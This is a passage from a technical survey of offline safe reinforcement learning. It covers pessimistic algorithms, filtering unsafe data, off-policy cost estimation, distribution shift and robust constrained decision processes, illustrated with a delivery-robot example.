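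This leads to good behaviour only if the log covers what the best policy would do and every policy that stays within the data does reasonably well by the true reward. Data from a near-optimal expert meet the second condition, because a policy can stay within them only by acting like the expert. Logs in which failed attempts end early often meet it too. For safety alone, it is enough that the log covers only safe states and that some safe policy can stay within them indefinitely.

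The effect weakened or disappeared when these conditions failed. Half-Cheetah recordings all last 1,000 steps, however badly the cheetah runs. Agents trained on them with wrong rewards usually did no better than a behaviour-cloned policy, except on expert data. Results were also poor with logs from many different policies, because these logs contained many ways to survive without doing the task. CQL, which is less reliably pessimistic in this sense, failed almost completely on the two-legged walker when trained with wrong rewards.

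This suggests a simple way to get a safe policy, by deleting the unsafe data and running a pessimistic algorithm on the rest. Li and colleagues tried this on Safety-Gymnasium by removing every transition with a cost. ATAC and PSPI then performed about as well as the best specialised method on each task, even though they were trained on less data and without the cost limit. Costs were generally low except in the circle tasks, where other methods also do poorly.

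The recipe can fail when the same action is sometimes safe and sometimes not. Deleting the five slips from the junction log leaves 95 ledge trips, all successful, so the ledge looks perfectly safe. The theorem assumes that the next states in the log occur with their real probabilities, and deleting only the bad outcomes breaks this assumption. A sounder filter would remove every record of an action that is too risky, including the trips that ended well, but the risk would first have to be estimated from the same records that the filter would delete.

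*Certified Safety Curation* (2026) offers a statistical guarantee for filtered data, but stresses that this guarantee covers the contents of the training set, not the behaviour of the resulting policy. A log with no violations has no unsafe examples from which to learn a cost function. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) uses a large language model to write the cost function, and keeps 100 unsafe samples per task to check it.

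### Estimating a policy's cost from the log

Designers would like to know how often a new policy will violate safety limits before they run it. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates this from data that other policies collected. Le and colleagues list three main approaches: importance weighting, direct methods based on regression, and doubly robust methods, which combine the other two.

*Importance weighting* multiplies each recorded trajectory's cost by

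[ π(a₀|s₀) / π_b(a₀|s₀) ] × [ π(a₁|s₁) / π_b(a₁|s₁) ] × …

where π_b is the behaviour policy, and averages the results. Trajectories that the new policy would be more likely to produce count for more. The estimate is correct on average if π_b is known and covers everything the new policy does, but it can vary enormously on long tasks. Suppose a trip involved 20 junctions, and the behaviour policy took the ledge 79% of the time at each. Only about 1% of trips would take the ledge every time, and each would have a weight of about 100. In a log of 126 trips, the estimated cost of always taking the ledge would depend on roughly one of them.

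*Fitted Q-evaluation* (FQE), a direct method that Le and colleagues introduced, avoids these products by learning a cost critic for the policy in question:

1. Start with any estimate Q₀.
2. For each record, compute the target c + γQ(s′, π(s′)), using the current estimate and the action that the new policy would take in the next state.
3. Fit a new Q to these targets by regression.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, then average Q(s, π(s)) over the starting states.

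The maze with the lobby and the dock shows the difference. Suppose the recorded trip from the office had a cost of 1 on the step from the hall to the dock, and the policy being evaluated goes from the lobby through the hall to the dock. The only recorded trip from the lobby turned off to the storeroom, so importance weighting gives it a weight of zero and estimates a cost of zero. FQE assigns a cost of 1 to the step from the hall to the dock, so with γ = 0.9 it estimates a cost of 0.9 from the lobby. In experiments by Le and colleagues, which included a simulated racing car, FQE was more accurate than other popular methods, especially with high-dimensional states. But FQE's estimates come from a fitted function, which may be wrong for rarely recorded actions.

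None of these approaches can make up for the absence of failures missing from the log. If an accident happens on average once in 1,000 trips, a log of 1,000 trips has a 37% chance of containing no example of it. To show with 95% confidence that a policy fails less than once in 10,000 trips, its designers would need about 30,000 recorded trips by that policy without a failure. Trips by other policies generally provide less information, because many of them receive little weight in the estimate of its failure rate.

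Even the modest limit of 0.10 is hard to verify at the junction. The ledge had five slips in 100 trips, which puts the 95% upper bound on its slip rate at 0.102. The long way had no slips in 25 trips, but its upper bound is 0.113, and bringing that below 0.10 would take 29 trips in total without a slip. On this evidence, the designers cannot certify that either route meets the limit, even in the building where they recorded the data.

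### A limit that fails in the next building

More trips in the source building could let the designers certify the ledge there, but its slip rate of 0.40 in the target would still break the limit. COptiDICE's upper bound would cover this change only if ε were at least 0.556, but a bound meant for sampling error should shrink as the log grows. A policy cloned only from the trips without slips would still slip on 31% of its trips in the target.

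*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested eight common safe RL algorithms on simulated diabetes treatment. Policies that kept blood sugar within the desired range for the patients used in training often broke safety margins with new patients, whose bodies responded differently. Because these algorithms can meet their limits in the training environment, a lack of data does not fully explain the failures.

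A *robust constrained* decision process applies the limit in the worst case:

maximise the minimum return over P in the uncertainty set, subject to: the maximum cost over P in the set ≤ κ

If the slip rate on the ledge may be up to 0.35 higher than in the source, its worst case is 0.40. To meet the limit, a policy can then take the ledge on at most a quarter of its trips. Always taking the ledge meets the limit only if the allowed increase is 0.05 or less. If the slip rate may rise by 0.35 on every route, no policy meets the limit, and the designers must accept more risk, justify assuming a smaller increase, or leave the robot switched off.

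Worst-case limits also make the problem harder to solve. Ganguly and Ghosh (2025), in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP*, explain that the usual Lagrangian approach loses its guarantee because the best penalised solution may no longer match the best solution under the limit. They also prove that the best policy may need memory even with rectangular uncertainty sets, for which the best unconstrained robust policy needs none.

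Their example can be restated with a robot that must collect an average of at least one unit of charge per trip. Its first stop is randomly either a delivery, worth one point, or a charger, worth one unit of charge. It then chooses a second stop of either kind. A robot that remembers its first stop can always choose the other kind, earning one point and one unit of charge on every trip. Suppose instead that the robot doesn't remember its first stop, and that the chance of starting with a delivery could be anything from 40% to 60%. It must choose the charger at least 60% of the time to guarantee enough charge, so in the worst case it earns at most 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 points per trip on average. Ganguly and Ghosh add the remaining budget to the state, which provides the missing memory.

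Their algorithm needs a simulator that can sample a next state for any state and action, which a log cannot do. The other robust constrained methods discussed here also collect their own data. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Miao and Zou, 2022) requires the limits to hold in every environment in the set, but its algorithm learns online. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (2024) extends an online method that updates the policy in small steps, and it bounds the worst-case violation at each step. RFQI (Panaganti and colleagues) learns robust policies from a fixed log, but its formulation has no cost limit. None of these papers tests a robust cost limit on a policy learned only from a log.

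*Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (2023) describes the approach that looks easiest to adapt to fixed data. It collects ordinary data in the training environment, then replaces the recorded next states with worse ones when it computes rewards and costs. The replacement step needs no new data, so it could in principle work on a log. However, the log may barely cover the altered states, such as those after a fall, and the cost estimates would be least reliable there.

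The diabetes study instead adds protection at run time, with a *shield* that uses predictions to check the policy's actions before they take effect. The shield works with any of the eight algorithms, and it improved safety for unfamiliar patients. A shield for the delivery robot would need to predict slips on the new floor, which it cannot learn to do from the source log.
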